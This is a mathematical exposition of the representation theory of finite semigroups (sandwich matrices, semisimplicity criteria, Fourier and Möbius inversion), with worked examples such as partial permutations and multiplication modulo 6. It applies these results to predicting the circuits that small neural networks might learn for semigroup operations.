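Let e be an idempotent in the apex, with maximal subgroup G. Because ee = e, the matrix of e is a projection onto a non-zero subspace, eV. The elements of G act on eV by invertible matrices. To show that this representation of G is irreducible, let v be any non-zero vector in eV. Since V is irreducible, the vectors sv span V as s runs over the semigroup, so the vectors esv span eV. Because ev = v, each esv equals (ese)v. Ganyushkin and colleagues use the fact that ese belongs to G if it lies in the apex, and otherwise lies below the apex and acts as zero.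 The vectors gv with g in G therefore span eV.

**Build back up.** Start now with an irreducible representation W of G. Choose one element from each box in the column of e, calling them s₁, …, sₙ, with s₁ = e. Take n copies of W, and write sᵢ ⊗ w for the vector w in copy i. An element t of the semigroup acts by the rule

t(sᵢ ⊗ w) = sⱼ ⊗ gw if tsᵢ = sⱼg, and 0 if tsᵢ leaves the column.

By Green's lemma, if tsᵢ stays in the column, exactly one sⱼ and one g in G satisfy this equation. The rule gives a representation U of the whole semigroup, whose dimension is n times that of W.

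U may contain a smaller preserved subspace, so we take a quotient. Let N be the set of vectors u in U for which esu = 0 for every s in the semigroup. The semigroup preserves N. If u is outside N, some vector esu is non-zero and lies in the first copy of W. Because W is irreducible, applying G to this vector gives vectors that span the first copy, and s₁, …, sₙ carry that copy to all the others. So u generates all of U, and the quotient U/N is irreducible. Projecting U/N with e gives back W. Ganyushkin and colleagues prove that no other irreducible representation with this apex gives back W, which completes the one-to-one correspondence.

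The space N is often zero, in which case the last step changes nothing. A matrix of group elements shows when this happens.

### The sandwich matrix

Alongside the elements sᵢ from the column of e, choose one element tₖ from each box in the row of e. Every element of the J-class then has the form sᵢgtₖ, with g in G. The product of two such elements is

(sᵢ g tₖ)(sⱼ h tₗ) = sᵢ (g · tₖsⱼ · h) tₗ.

The middle product tₖsⱼ either belongs to G or lies below the J-class. The entry of the sandwich matrix P in row k and column j is tₖsⱼ if this product is in G, and 0 otherwise. P is called a sandwich matrix because this entry sits between g and h. *Representations of Munn algebras and related semigroups* (2022) writes the same multiplication rule as a · b = aμb, where a and b are matrices with at most one non-zero entry and μ is the sandwich matrix.

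The sandwich matrix P determines N. Applying tₖ to a vector s₁ ⊗ w₁ + … + sₙ ⊗ wₙ gives e ⊗ (Pₖ₁w₁ + … + Pₖₙwₙ). The vector is in N exactly when this sum is zero for every k, so N is the null space of the matrix W(P), obtained by replacing each group element in P with its matrix in the representation W. The irreducible representation is the quotient by N, so its dimension is the rank of W(P).

In *Representation theory of finite semigroups over semirings*, Izhakian, Rhodes and Steinberg (2018) reach the same answer by describing the irreducible representation as the span of the rows of W(P). *On the theta representations of finite inverse monoids* (2020) interprets W(P) as a map from U to another standard construction, the coinduced representation. According to *Projective indecomposable modules and quivers for monoid algebras* (2017), choosing different sᵢ and tₖ only multiplies P on either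 side by diagonal matrices of group elements, so the rank stays the same.

The grid shows which entries of P are zero. An entry is non-zero exactly when the box in the corresponding row and column contains an idempotent. Izhakian and colleagues use this pattern of zeros to classify representations over true-false values instead of numbers.

### The seven partial permutations of two points

The partial permutations of the points 1 and 2 are the identity, the swap, four maps defined at only one point, and the empty map. From here on, the product st of two maps means "first t, then s", as with matrices that act on column vectors. The flip-flop table uses the opposite order. Reversing the order exchanges the rows and columns of each grid but leaves the J-classes unchanged.

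Two of these maps are in the same J-class if they are defined at the same number of points. The two permutations form a group, and so does the empty map. The four one-point maps form this grid:

| | Defined at 1 | Defined at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Image is 1** | 1→1 (idempotent) | 2→1 |
| **Image is 2** | 1→2 | 2→2 (idempotent) |

Let e be the map 1→1. The maximal subgroup at e contains only e. The column of e gives s₁ = (1→1) and s₂ = (1→2), and its row gives t₁ = (1→1) and t₂ = (2→1). The products t₁s₁ and t₂s₂ both equal e, while t₁s₂ and t₂s₁ are the empty map, which lies below this J-class. The sandwich matrix is therefore the 2 × 2 identity matrix, with e written as 1. Its rank is 2, so this J-class gives one irreducible representation of dimension 2.

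The permutations give two irreducible representations of dimension 1. One is the trivial representation of the group and the other is the sign, and each sends every other map to 0. The empty map gives the representation that sends every map to 1. In the table, (a b; c d) denotes the matrix with rows a b and c d.

| Map | Apex: empty map | Apex: one-point maps | Apex: permutations, trivial | Apex: permutations, sign |
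|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | (0 0; 0 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1→1 | 1 | (1 0; 0 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1→2 | 1 | (0 0; 1 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 2→1 | 1 | (0 1; 0 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 2→2 | 1 | (0 0; 0 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Identity | 1 | (1 0; 0 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Swap | 1 | (0 1; 1 0) | 1 | −1 |

The dimensions are 1, 2, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 7, the number of maps. Linear combinations of the matrix entries can give any function on the monoid, which is the property a Fourier transform on it needs. For example, half the difference between the last two columns is 1 on the swap and 0 on every other map. The lower left entry of the 2 × 2 matrices is 1 on both the swap and 1→2, so subtracting the first function from it gives a function that is 1 only on 1→2 and 0 elsewhere. Similar subtractions give such a function for each of the other maps.

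Published results confirm both the dimensions and the sum. Everitt proves that partial permutations of n points, acting on n coordinates, give an irreducible representation whose apex is the class of one-point maps. For n = 2, this is the two-dimensional representation. *Inverse Monoid Topological Quantum Field Theories and Open-Closed Grand Canonical Symmetric Orbifolds* gives a rule for every finite inverse monoid. If a J-class has k idempotents, each d-dimensional irreducible representation of its maximal subgroup gives an irreducible representation of the monoid with dimension kd. The squares of these dimensions, taken over all J-classes, add up to the number of elements in the monoid. For the partial permutations of three points, the dimensions are 1, 3, 3, 3, 1, 1 and 2, and their squares add up to 34.

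### The four maps from a two-point set to itself

The four functions from one bit to one bit are "keep", "toggle", "write 0" and "write 1". They form two J-classes. The upper one is the group {keep, toggle}, and the lower one contains both writes. The writes share a class because following either one with "toggle" gives the other.

The group {keep, toggle} gives two irreducible representations, the trivial one and the sign. In the lower J-class, we can take "write 0" as e. Multiplying e on the left can produce either write, so both writes are in its column. Multiplying e on the right performs another operation before "write 0", which doesn't change the result, so the row of e contains only e. The grid has two rows and one column, and both boxes contain idempotents. The sandwich matrix is therefore (1 1), which has rank 1.

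Building up from the trivial representation of {write 0} gives a representation U on the plane, with one coordinate for each state of the bit:

| Operation | Effect on (x, y) |
|---|---|
| Keep | (x, y) |
| Toggle | (y, x) |
| Write 0 | (x + y, 0) |
| Write 1 | (0, x + y) |

The null space of (1 1) is the line of vectors (x, −x), which all four operations preserve. Dividing it out leaves only the sum x + y, which no operation changes. The result is the trivial representation, so the complete list of irreducible representations is:

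| | Keep | Toggle | Write 0 | Write 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Apex: writes** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Apex: permutations, trivial** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Apex: permutations, sign** | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

All three irreducible representations have dimension 1, so the squares of their dimensions add up to 3, although the monoid has four elements. The last two columns are identical, so no combination of these representations can distinguish "write 0" from "write 1". Using only irreducible representations therefore discards one of the four dimensions.

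The representation on the plane distinguishes the two writes, but it does not split into irreducible pieces. On the line of vectors (x, −x), "toggle" acts as −1 and both writes act as 0, which is the sign representation. Any other preserved line would contain a vector with x + y ≠ 0. The two writes would send that vector to different axes, so the line could not contain both results. Everitt proves that the corresponding representation fails to split for more than two points. For any number of points, *Topology and monoid representations I* (2023) determines how the trivial representation can join with representations of the permutations without splitting. For two points, the only such combination, up to scale, joins the trivial representation to the sign, as in the plane.

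With three points, a single sandwich matrix can lose a dimension for one representation of its group but not for another. Consider the 18 functions from {1, 2, 3} to itself whose image has two points. They form a J-class with three rows, one for each image, and three columns, one for each way to merge two of the points. The maximal subgroup has two elements, an identity 1 and a swap σ. One choice of sᵢ and tₖ gives

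P = (1 1 0; 1 0 σ; 0 1 1).

The trivial representation of the group replaces σ by 1, which makes the determinant −2, so the rank is 3. The sign representation replaces σ by −1, which makes the determinant 0, and the rank is 2. The same J-class therefore gives irreducible representations of dimensions 3 and 2, although both had dimension 3 before the division by N. The result for the sign agrees with Everitt's finding that the vectors whose coordinates add up to zero form an irreducible representation with this J-class as its apex.

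### When the algebra is semisimple

The missing dimensions make up the radical, the part of the semigroup algebra that every irreducible representation sends to zero. Over the complex numbers, dividing the algebra by its radical leaves a product of full matrix algebras, as *Projective indecomposable modules and quivers for monoid algebras* explains. Each irreducible representation of dimension d supplies the d × d matrices, which have dimension d². Therefore

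number of elements = sum of the d² + dimension of the radical.

The algebra is semisimple exactly when the radical is zero. For the four maps, the radical has dimension 1 and consists of the multiples of (write 0) − (write 1).

The complex algebra of a finite monoid is semisimple exactly when every J-class is regular and every sandwich matrix is invertible over the algebra of the corresponding maximal subgroup. This criterion follows from the theorem by counting dimensions.

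Suppose a regular J-class has r rows, c columns and a maximal subgroup G with m elements, and therefore rcm elements in total. Each d-dimensional irreducible representation of G gives an irreducible representation of the semigroup with dimension at most d·min(r, c). The squares of the dimensions for G add up to m, so the squares for this J-class add up to at most m·min(r, c)². This sum equals rcm only if r = c and W(P) has full rank for every irreducible representation W of G. Together, these two conditions are equivalent to P being invertible over the algebra of G. A J-class that is not regular has elements but gives no irreducible representations, so the sum of squares for a semigroup with such a J-class is always less than its number of elements.

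#### Groups, semilattices and inverse semigroups

A group has one J-class with one box, and its sandwich matrix is (1). In a semilattice, every element is its own J-class, also with the matrix (1). A semilattice therefore has one irreducible representation for each element, and all of them have dimension 1. For maximum on the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the irreducible representations are "x is at most 1", "x is at most 2" and the trivial representation.

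Inverse semigroups include groups and semilattices. Everitt notes that every row and column of an inverse semigroup's grid contains exactly one idempotent. The sandwich matrix therefore has exactly one non-zero entry in each row and column, so it is invertible. *Description of the Characters and Factor Representations of Infinite Symmetric Inverse Semigroup* (2011) credits Munn and Oganesyan with independent proofs that finite inverse semigroups have semisimple algebras over any field of characteristic zero, such as the complex numbers. Over a field of prime characteristic, the same holds if the prime does not divide the size of any subgroup.

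Ganyushkin and colleagues show that in a semigroup made up only of idempotents, products within a J-class never leave the class, and every irreducible representation has dimension 1 and takes only the values 0 and 1. All entries of the sandwich matrix are therefore 1, so the matrix is invertible only if it is 1 × 1. This agrees with a result that Steinberg (2021) cites in *Factoring the Dedekind-Frobenius determinant of a semigroup*, that a semigroup of idempotents has a semisimple complex algebra if and only if it is commutative. The flip-flop monoid is not commutative, so its complex algebra is not semisimple. The monoid has three elements but only two irreducible representations, both of dimension 1.

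Steinberg also gives a necessary condition for semisimplicity that is easy to check from a multiplication table. If the complex algebra is semisimple, then for each element s, the equations sx = x and xs = x have the same number of solutions x. For s = "write 0" among the four maps, the only solution of sx = x is "write 0", but both writes satisfy xs = x. Steinberg uses this comparison to show that the monoid of all maps from an n-point set to itself never has a semisimple complex algebra for n ≥ 2. The condition is not sufficient, because every commutative semigroup satisfies it, including multiplication modulo 4, whose complex algebra is not semisimple.

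#### All square matrices over a finite field

The n × n matrices over a finite field form a monoid under multiplication. It is not an inverse monoid for n ≥ 2, because different idempotents can share a row. Its complex algebra is still semisimple. *Generic representation theory of finite fields in nondescribing characteristic* (2014) traces this result to L. G. Kovács's 1992 paper, which followed an announcement by Faddeev and related work by Okniński and Putcha. The 2014 paper also mentions an apparently unpublished proof by Munn.

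Each J-class consists of the matrices of a given rank r, and its maximal subgroup is the group of invertible r × r matrices. *Representations of finite matrix monoids* (Harman, Snowden and Zelingher, 2025) states Kovács's theorem as a decomposition of the monoid algebra into matrix algebras, with one factor for each rank r. That factor consists of the N(r) × N(r) matrices with entries in the group algebra of the maximal subgroup, where N(r) is the number of r-dimensional subspaces.

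The 16 matrices of size 2 × 2 with entries 0 and 1, under arithmetic modulo 2, illustrate the theorem. Nine have rank 1, because such a matrix is determined by its image and the line it sends to zero, and there are three possible lines for each. The product of two rank-1 matrices is zero exactly when the right-hand factor's image is the line that the left-hand factor sends to zero. In a suitable order, the sandwich matrix is therefore (0 1 1; 1 0 1; 1 1 0). Its determinant is 2, so it is invertible over the complex numbers, and this J-class gives an irreducible representation of dimension 3. The zero matrix gives one of dimension 1, and the six invertible matrices, which form a copy of the permutations of three objects, give dimensions 1, 1 and 2. The squares of these dimensions add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 16.

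The key step in Kovács's proof is to find a combination of matrices of rank at most r that acts as an identity for all of them. Harman and colleagues give an explicit formula for this combination. In the example with r = 1, the formula gives half the sum of the six idempotents of rank 1, minus half the sum of the other three matrices of rank 1, minus half the zero matrix. No single matrix of rank 1 can act as this identity, since multiplying by it sends some other matrix of rank 1 to zero. Steinberg found a shorter proof of Kovács's theorem that treats the multiplication table as a matrix of variables.

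#### The examples compared

The theorem and the criterion give the following results for the operations discussed so far:

| Monoid | Elements | Dimensions of irreducible representations | Sum of squares | Dimension of radical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication modulo 6 | 6 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Multiplication modulo 4 | 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Maximum on 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0 |
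| Flip-flop | 3 | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Addition capped at 3 | 4 | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Partial permutations of two points | 7 | 1, 2, 1, 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Partial permutations of three points | 34 | 1, 3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 2 | 34 | 0 |
| All maps on two points | 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| All maps on three points | 27 | 1, 3, 2, 1, 1, 2 | 20 | 7 |
| 2 × 2 matrices modulo 2 | 16 | 1, 3, 1, 1, 2 | 16 | 0 |

The radical has two causes in these examples. Multiplication modulo 4 and capped addition have J-classes that are not regular. In the flip-flop and the two monoids of all maps, every J-class is regular, but a sandwich matrix is not invertible.

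These calculations quickly become impractical by hand as the monoid grows, since there are nⁿ maps from an n-point set to itself. Charles (2023), in *Computing character tables and Cartan matrices of finite monoids*, considers it inefficient to compute characters by constructing each representation from the theorem. Charles's algorithm instead counts the elements s that satisfy hsk = s for given h and k, and uses the maximal subgroups and related groups to avoid checking every element.

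## What circuit does the decomposition predict?

GCR fails on semigroups because its readout needs an inverse for every candidate answer. For a group, this readout is an inverse Fourier transform. Mathematicians have extended Fourier inversion to all finite inverse semigroups, which include semilattices and multiplication modulo a square-free number (one not divisible by any square larger than 1). Their formulas give a readout that works without inverses. The theorems below come from the works cited with them, but applying them to networks is a deduction. It shows which features a network could use, but not which ones a network would learn in training.

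### The readout as an inverse Fourier transform

Malandro (2012), in *Fourier Inversion for Finite Inverse Semigroups*, defines the transform of a function f as f̂(ρ) = Σ f(g) ρ(g), summed over all elements g. For a group G, the inversion formula is then

f(c) = (1/|G|) Σ d · tr( f̂(ρ) ρ(c⁻¹) ), summed over the irreducible representations ρ, of dimension d.

He and colleagues instead put the factor 1/|G| and the inverse in the transform.

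Let f be 1 on the product ab and 0 elsewhere. Its transform at ρ is the matrix ρ(ab), which GCR computes in its second step. The inversion formula turns these matrices into a weighted sum of the characters of abc⁻¹. This sum equals 1 if c = ab and 0 otherwise. GCR uses only the terms of this sum for the few representations a network has learned.

For a semigroup, the readout must likewise turn the matrices ρ(ab) into a function that is 1 on ab and 0 elsewhere. It can do this whenever the semigroup algebra is semisimple, because the entries of the irreducible representations then span all functions on the semigroup.

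### Yes-or-no tests for maximum and greatest common divisor

Semilattices are the simplest case because no frequencies appear. For the maximum operation, each irreducible representation has a threshold t and maps a to 1 if a is at most t and to 0 otherwise. Multiplying the values for a and b gives the value for their maximum.

As t increases, the result changes from 0 to 1 when t reaches the answer. Subtracting neighbouring tests therefore picks out the answer. On the numbers 1 to 4, the maximum of 2 and 3 works out as follows:

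| t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is 2 at most t? | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Is 3 at most t? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Product of the two results | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Score of t (product minus its left neighbour) | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 |

A small network can carry out this calculation exactly. Its embedding stores the test results, and one neuron for each t multiplies two results u and v by computing ReLU(u + v − 1). The readout scores candidate c by subtracting the output of neuron c − 1 from the output of neuron c.

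For greatest common divisor, each test checks whether a number d divides an input. d divides the greatest common divisor of a and b exactly when it divides both. Reading off the answer takes more than one subtraction, because the divisors do not form a single chain. For example, 2 and 3 both divide 6, but neither divides the other.

The same problem arises in counting. Among the numbers 1 to 12, all 12 are multiples of 1, six are multiples of 2, four of 3 and two of 6. The number that share no factor with 6 other than 1 is therefore 12 − 6 − 4 + 2 = 4. Adding 2 corrects for subtracting the multiples of 6 twice.

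This procedure is Möbius inversion. Suppose that f is a function on a finite ordered set, and that g(x) is the sum of f(y) over all y ≥ x. Then

f(x) = Σ μ(x, y) g(y), summed over all y ≥ x.

The coefficients μ(x, y) are the values of the Möbius function, which *Discrete Signal Processing on Meet/Join Lattices* (Püschel, Seifert and Wendler, 2020) defines recursively. The definition sets μ(x, x) = 1 and, for x < y, sets μ(x, y) to minus the sum of μ(x, z) over all z with x ≤ z < y. For the divisors of 6, this gives μ(1, 1) = 1, μ(1, 2) = −1, μ(1, 3) = −1 and μ(1, 6) = 1, as in the count above. In a chain, the values are 1, −1, 0, 0 and so on, which is why maximum needs only one subtraction.

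Let T(d) be the result of the test "does d divide the answer?". For greatest common divisor on the divisors of 6, the scores are:

| Candidate | Score | Value when the answer is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | T(6) | 0 |
| 2 | T(2) − T(6) | **1** |
| 3 | T(3) − T(6) | 0 |
| 1 | T(1) − T(2) − T(3) + T(6) | 0 |

These tests are the counterpart of waves for addition, where shifting the input only multiplies each wave by a number. Püschel and colleagues define a shift on a semilattice as replacing x with the combination of x and a fixed element a. They prove that every such shift multiplies each test by 0 or 1, and that the tests form a basis for all functions on the semilattice. They also define a measure of how much each test varies under these shifts. Ordering the tests by this measure reproduces the order of the semilattice, just as waves are ordered by frequency.

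### The Fourier transform of an inverse semigroup

An inverse semigroup can have both an order, as a semilattice does, and non-trivial subgroups. Its Fourier transform combines Möbius inversion with ordinary group transforms. *Fast Fourier Transforms for the Rook Monoid* (Malandro and Rockmore, 2007) defines this transform for partial permutations, and *Fast Fourier Transforms for Finite Inverse Semigroups* (Malandro, 2009) covers every finite inverse semigroup.

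Malandro and Rockmore give election ballots as an application. A voter who ranks only some of the candidates submits a partial permutation, which sends those candidates to places in the ranking. In the 1980 presidential election of the American Psychological Association, only a third of the voters ranked every candidate. Let f(s) be the number of voters who cast exactly the ballot s. The transform begins by replacing f(s) with g(s), the number of voters whose ballots include every placement in s and possibly others.

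In general, an element s is a restriction of t if s = et for some idempotent e. For partial permutations, this means that s agrees with t wherever s is defined. The transform has four steps:

1. Replace each f(s) with g(s), the sum of f(t) over all t that have s as a restriction.
2. Sort the elements of each J-class by domain and range. A J-class with r idempotents splits into r² sets, each with as many elements as its maximal subgroup.
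3. Match each set with the maximal subgroup and apply that group's ordinary Fourier transform.
4. For each d-dimensional irreducible representation of the group, arrange the r² resulting matrices in an r × r grid. This gives one matrix of size rd × rd.

For the 34 partial permutations of three points, the third step uses one transform on the group of six permutations, nine on a group of two elements, and ten on a group of one element.

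The first step works because it separates the J-classes. Steinberg (2006), in *Möbius Functions and Semigroup Representation Theory II*, describes the change of coordinates behind it, which extends a method that Solomon had used for semilattices. The new basis, called the groupoid basis, contains one vector ⌊s⌋ for each element s. This vector is the sum of all restrictions t of s, each multiplied by μ(t, s). For the partial permutations of two points, for example,

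⌊swap⌋ = swap − (1→2) − (2→1) + (empty map).

The product ⌊s⌋⌊t⌋ equals ⌊st⌋ if the domain of s is exactly the range of t, and 0 otherwise. Vectors from different J-classes therefore multiply to zero, so the algebra splits into one part for each J-class. In a group, the only restriction of an element is the element itself, so ⌊s⌋ = s and the first step changes nothing.

Malandro also proves formulas for the inverse transform. Applying them to the function that is 1 on ab and 0 elsewhere gives a readout in two stages. The first stage computes a test for each candidate c:

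T(c) = (1/|G|) Σ d · tr( ρ(ab) ρ(c\*) ).

Here G is the maximal subgroup in the J-class of c, and c\* is the unique partner of c, which undoes c on its range. The sum runs over the irreducible representations of G. Each has dimension d and gives a representation ρ of the whole semigroup. The test T(c) equals 1 if c is a restriction of ab, and 0 otherwise.

The second stage applies Möbius inversion:

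score(c) = Σ μ(c, t) T(t), summed over all t that have c as a restriction.

The score is 1 for c = ab and 0 for every other candidate. In a group, c is a restriction of ab only if c = ab, so the first stage already gives the answer and the readout is the same as GCR's. In a semilattice, each group G has one element, so the first stage consists of the yes-or-no tests and the second stage subtracts them.

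The partial permutations of two points show why both stages are necessary. Suppose that the product is the swap and the candidate is 1→2, whose partner is 2→1. In the two-dimensional representation,

ρ(swap)ρ(2→1) = (0 1; 1 0)(0 1; 0 0) = (0 0; 0 1).

The trace is 1 whether the product is the swap or 1→2, because 1→2 is a restriction of the swap. To distinguish them, the second stage subtracts T(swap), which is 1 if the product is the swap and 0 if it is 1→2. The score of 1→2 is therefore 0 when the product is the swap and 1 when it is 1→2.

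### Multiplication modulo a square-free number

Let n be a product of distinct primes. By the Chinese remainder theorem, a number modulo n is determined by its remainders modulo these primes, and multiplication acts on each remainder separately. Since multiplication is commutative, every irreducible representation has dimension 1 and equals its character.

Modulo a prime p, there are p characters. The group of non-zero remainders has p − 1 characters, which extend to the whole monoid by taking the value 0 at 0. The other character is 1 everywhere. Multiplying together one character for each prime factor of n gives a character modulo n. Parízek and Schwarz (1961) prove in *Semi-Characters of the Multiplicative Semigroup of Integers Modulo m* that every character is such a product.

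There are therefore exactly n characters. This agrees with Hewitt and Zuckerman (1960), who prove in *The Multiplicative Semigroup of Integers Modulo m* that the number of characters for any modulus is the product of 1 + pᵏ − pᵏ⁻¹ over the primes p dividing it, where k is the exponent of p. Each factor is p when k = 1, so their product is n here. If a prime repeats, there are fewer characters than numbers. For example, Parízek and Schwarz find 175 for the modulus 360.

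To find a character's apex, let d be the product of the primes for which the chosen factor is 1 everywhere. For every other prime, the factor is 0 on multiples of that prime, so the character is non-zero at x exactly when the greatest common divisor of x and n divides d. The apex is the lowest J-class on which the character is non-zero, which consists of the numbers whose greatest common divisor with n is d. The number of characters with this apex is the product of p − 1 over the primes that do not divide d, which is also the size of the class.

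For example, 165 = 3 · 5 · 11 has eight J-classes:

| Greatest common divisor with 165 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 11 | 15 | 33 | 55 | 165 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the class, and characters with this apex | 80 | 40 | 20 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Hewitt and Zuckerman construct the same characters from the maximal subgroups. Suppose ψ is a character of the group in the class of d, and e is the identity of that group. The extended character's value at x is ψ(ex) if ex lies in the class, and 0 otherwise. The extended character therefore has the same value at x and ex, which makes products between different classes possible but also causes the tie in the next example.

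### Product 5 modulo 6

The six characters modulo 6 are:

| Character | Apex | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | {0} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Is x odd? | {3} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Is x not a multiple of 3? | {2, 4} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign modulo 3 | {2, 4} | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Is x odd and not a multiple of 3? | {1, 5} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
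| Sign modulo 3 if x is odd, otherwise 0 | {1, 5} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

"Sign modulo 3" is 1 if x leaves remainder 1, −1 if it leaves remainder 2, and 0 if x is a multiple of 3. A network can multiply two of these values with the same four neurons that multiply signs in a group, because the neurons' combined output is twice the product even when one of the values is 0.

Suppose that the product is 5, as in 1 · 5. The two characters with apex {2, 4} have the same values at 5 as at 2, because 4 · 5 = 20, which is 2 modulo 6. Since 2 is its own local inverse, its test is

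T(2) = ½(1 · 1 + (−1) · (−1)) = 1.

These characters therefore score the candidate 2 as highly as they can, although the product is 5. The candidates 3 and 0 also pass their tests, because 3 · 5 is 3 modulo 6 and 0 · 5 is 0. Möbius inversion removes the three false positives:

| Candidate | Test | Exact score | Value for product 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | T(0) − T(2) − T(3) − T(4) + T(1) + T(5) | 0 |
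| 1 | 0 | T(1) | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | T(2) − T(5) | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | T(3) − T(1) − T(5) | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | T(4) − T(1) | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | T(5) | **1** |

A network must therefore use the class of the product as well as the local characters. It could do this by gating, which means detecting the class and suppressing candidates outside it. The detector needs only the four characters whose values are all 0 or 1. For example, subtracting "is x odd and not a multiple of 3?" from "is x not a multiple of 3?" gives 1 on {2, 4} and 0 elsewhere. For 165, eight such characters suffice. Chen and colleagues assume this order in the monoid extension and call it "routing before scoring".

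The gate can only act after the multiplication. In 5 · 4 = 2, the factor 5 belongs to {1, 5}, but it must have non-zero features in the block for {2, 4}, or multiplying the features would give 0. If the network erased each input's features outside the input's own class, it could not multiply numbers from different classes in this way.

The network could use negative terms in the readout instead of gating. The output weights for the candidate 2 would then include characters with apex {1, 5}, combined to subtract T(5). This needs no separate detector, since the readout is linear.

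The network could also give higher J-classes larger weights. A prediction is correct if the right candidate has the highest score, even if other scores are not zero. The candidates that pass their tests are the product and its other restrictions, which all lie in lower J-classes. The product therefore scores highest if candidates in higher classes receive larger scores for passing. For odd square-free n, summing all the characters of each class without dividing by |G| gives suitable weights, because each class is larger than those below it. Modulo 15, for example, the candidates 1, 6, 10 and 0 score 8, 4, 2 and 1 when the product is 1. This fails modulo 6, where {1, 5} and {2, 4} are the same size, so the candidates 5 and 2 tie when the product is 5.

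These methods produce different patterns of scores among the wrong answers. Exact negative terms give all wrong answers the same score. If higher classes have larger weights and there is no gate, candidates 2, 3 and 0 should score above 1 and 4 when the product is 5. With a complete gate, all candidates outside {1, 5} should fall together.

### How many characters does a network need?

Few trained networks would need all n characters. Chen and colleagues point out that the characters chosen within a class only have to be faithful together, meaning the local identity is the only element on which they all equal 1. In {2, 4}, the sign modulo 3 is enough. The numbers that share no factor with 15 need at least two characters because their group is not cyclic, so no single character separates all its elements.

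A network can save more by handling each prime separately. For each prime p that does not divide the candidate c, it compares the remainders of ab and c modulo p, using one faithful character of the non-zero remainders. For each p that divides c, it computes 1 minus the indicator that p does not divide ab, which gives 1 if p divides ab and 0 otherwise. Each comparison gives at most 1, and equals 1 only if ab and c have the same remainder modulo p. The sum over all primes is therefore highest at c = ab.

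Modulo 165, this circuit needs one sign, two planes of sines and cosines, three tests for divisibility, and a constant. Together these take up nine real dimensions, although there are 165 characters. None of these features has the class of invertible numbers as its apex, even though that class contains 80 numbers. A network could therefore have a separate block for every J-class but doesn't need to, so finding no block for one class would not refute the claim that the network uses characters.

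### When the order of multiplication matters

An irreducible representation of a non-commutative semigroup can have more than one dimension, and its dimension is the rank of a sandwich matrix. If every maximal subgroup has one element, each regular J-class gives only one block, whose dimension is the rank of what *Generalized diagram categories and monoids, and their representations* (2025) calls the Gram matrix. Tubbenhauer warns that for larger subgroups this smaller matrix is generally not enough to determine the dimensions, so one needs the full sandwich matrix.

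The 18 maps from three points to themselves that have a two-point image form a J-class whose sandwich matrix has rank 3 for the trivial representation and rank 2 for the sign representation. Networks that use irreducible representations should therefore have a 3 × 3 block, a 2 × 2 block or both for this J-class. The two blocks have 9 + 4 = 13 entries in total, fewer than the 18 maps. Features outside these blocks belong to the question of what irreducible representations do not capture.

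*Representation gaps of rigid planar diagram monoids* (2025) studies the "representation gap" of a monoid, which is the smallest dimension of a non-trivial irreducible representation. In a network that follows the theorem, no non-trivial block can be smaller than this gap, so if the gap is large, the network would have no small non-trivial blocks to start from.

The readout may also need more than a partner for each candidate. The 2 × 2 matrices with entries modulo 2 have a semisimple algebra but do not form an inverse monoid. Their class of rank-1 matrices has the sandwich matrix P = (0 1 1; 1 0 1; 1 1 0), whose inverse is

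P⁻¹ = ½(−1 1 1; 1 −1 1; 1 1 −1).

If the product has rank 1, multiplying its 3 × 3 block by P⁻¹ leaves a single 1, whose row and column identify the answer. In suitable coordinates, the readout weights for each rank-1 candidate are therefore proportional to −1, 1 and 1. No element of the monoid has these weights as its matrix, so no element can replace c⁻¹ in GCR. The negative weight separates candidates within one J-class, unlike the negative terms modulo 6, which separate different classes.

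### Predictions that can fail

The theorems above imply the following predictions for a network that represents its inputs by irreducible representations and multiplies those representations.

| Property | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Number and size of blocks | For commutative operations, features form lines and planes, with no more characters for each apex than its maximal subgroup has elements | Features that do not split into a few lines and planes of this kind |
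| Where features vanish | A feature with apex d is 0 on every class whose greatest common divisor with n does not divide d | A periodic feature for remainders modulo 11 that stays large on multiples of 11 |
| Frequencies across classes | A frequency with apex d recurs in every class whose greatest common divisor with n divides d, in the same directions of the embedding | Unrelated frequencies in these classes, or the same frequency in unrelated directions |
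| Class detection | The network uses a gate, negative terms between classes, or larger weights for higher classes | Correct answers that do not depend on any of these |
| Blocks when order matters | Block dimensions equal the ranks of sandwich matrices | A 3 × 3 sign block for the two-point-image maps on three points |

A single character can recur on some classes and vanish on others. Modulo 165, a character with apex 15 depends only on the remainder modulo 11, so it should appear with the same frequency on the classes with greatest common divisors 1, 3, 5 and 15, and vanish on the other four. A Fourier analysis of each class separately can find the recurring frequency, but it cannot show whether the network uses one character or several with the same frequency. Comparing directions in the embedding helps distinguish these cases.

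A good fit that uses every irreducible representation is weak evidence, because when the algebra is semisimple, the entries of these representations can reproduce any function on the semigroup, including a memorised table. The predictions are informative only if a few representations account for the network's features, and if those features vanish and recur where they should.

A network can compute the maximum without multiplying characters. If its embedding stores each number from 1 to m as a single coordinate, it can compute x = max(a, b) as b + ReLU(a − b). The readout can then give each candidate c the score cx − c²/2, which is highest at c = x. The stored number is a combination of the yes-or-no tests, since a equals m minus the number of tests with t < m that a passes. The tests would therefore fit this embedding perfectly, even though the network never multiplies their results.

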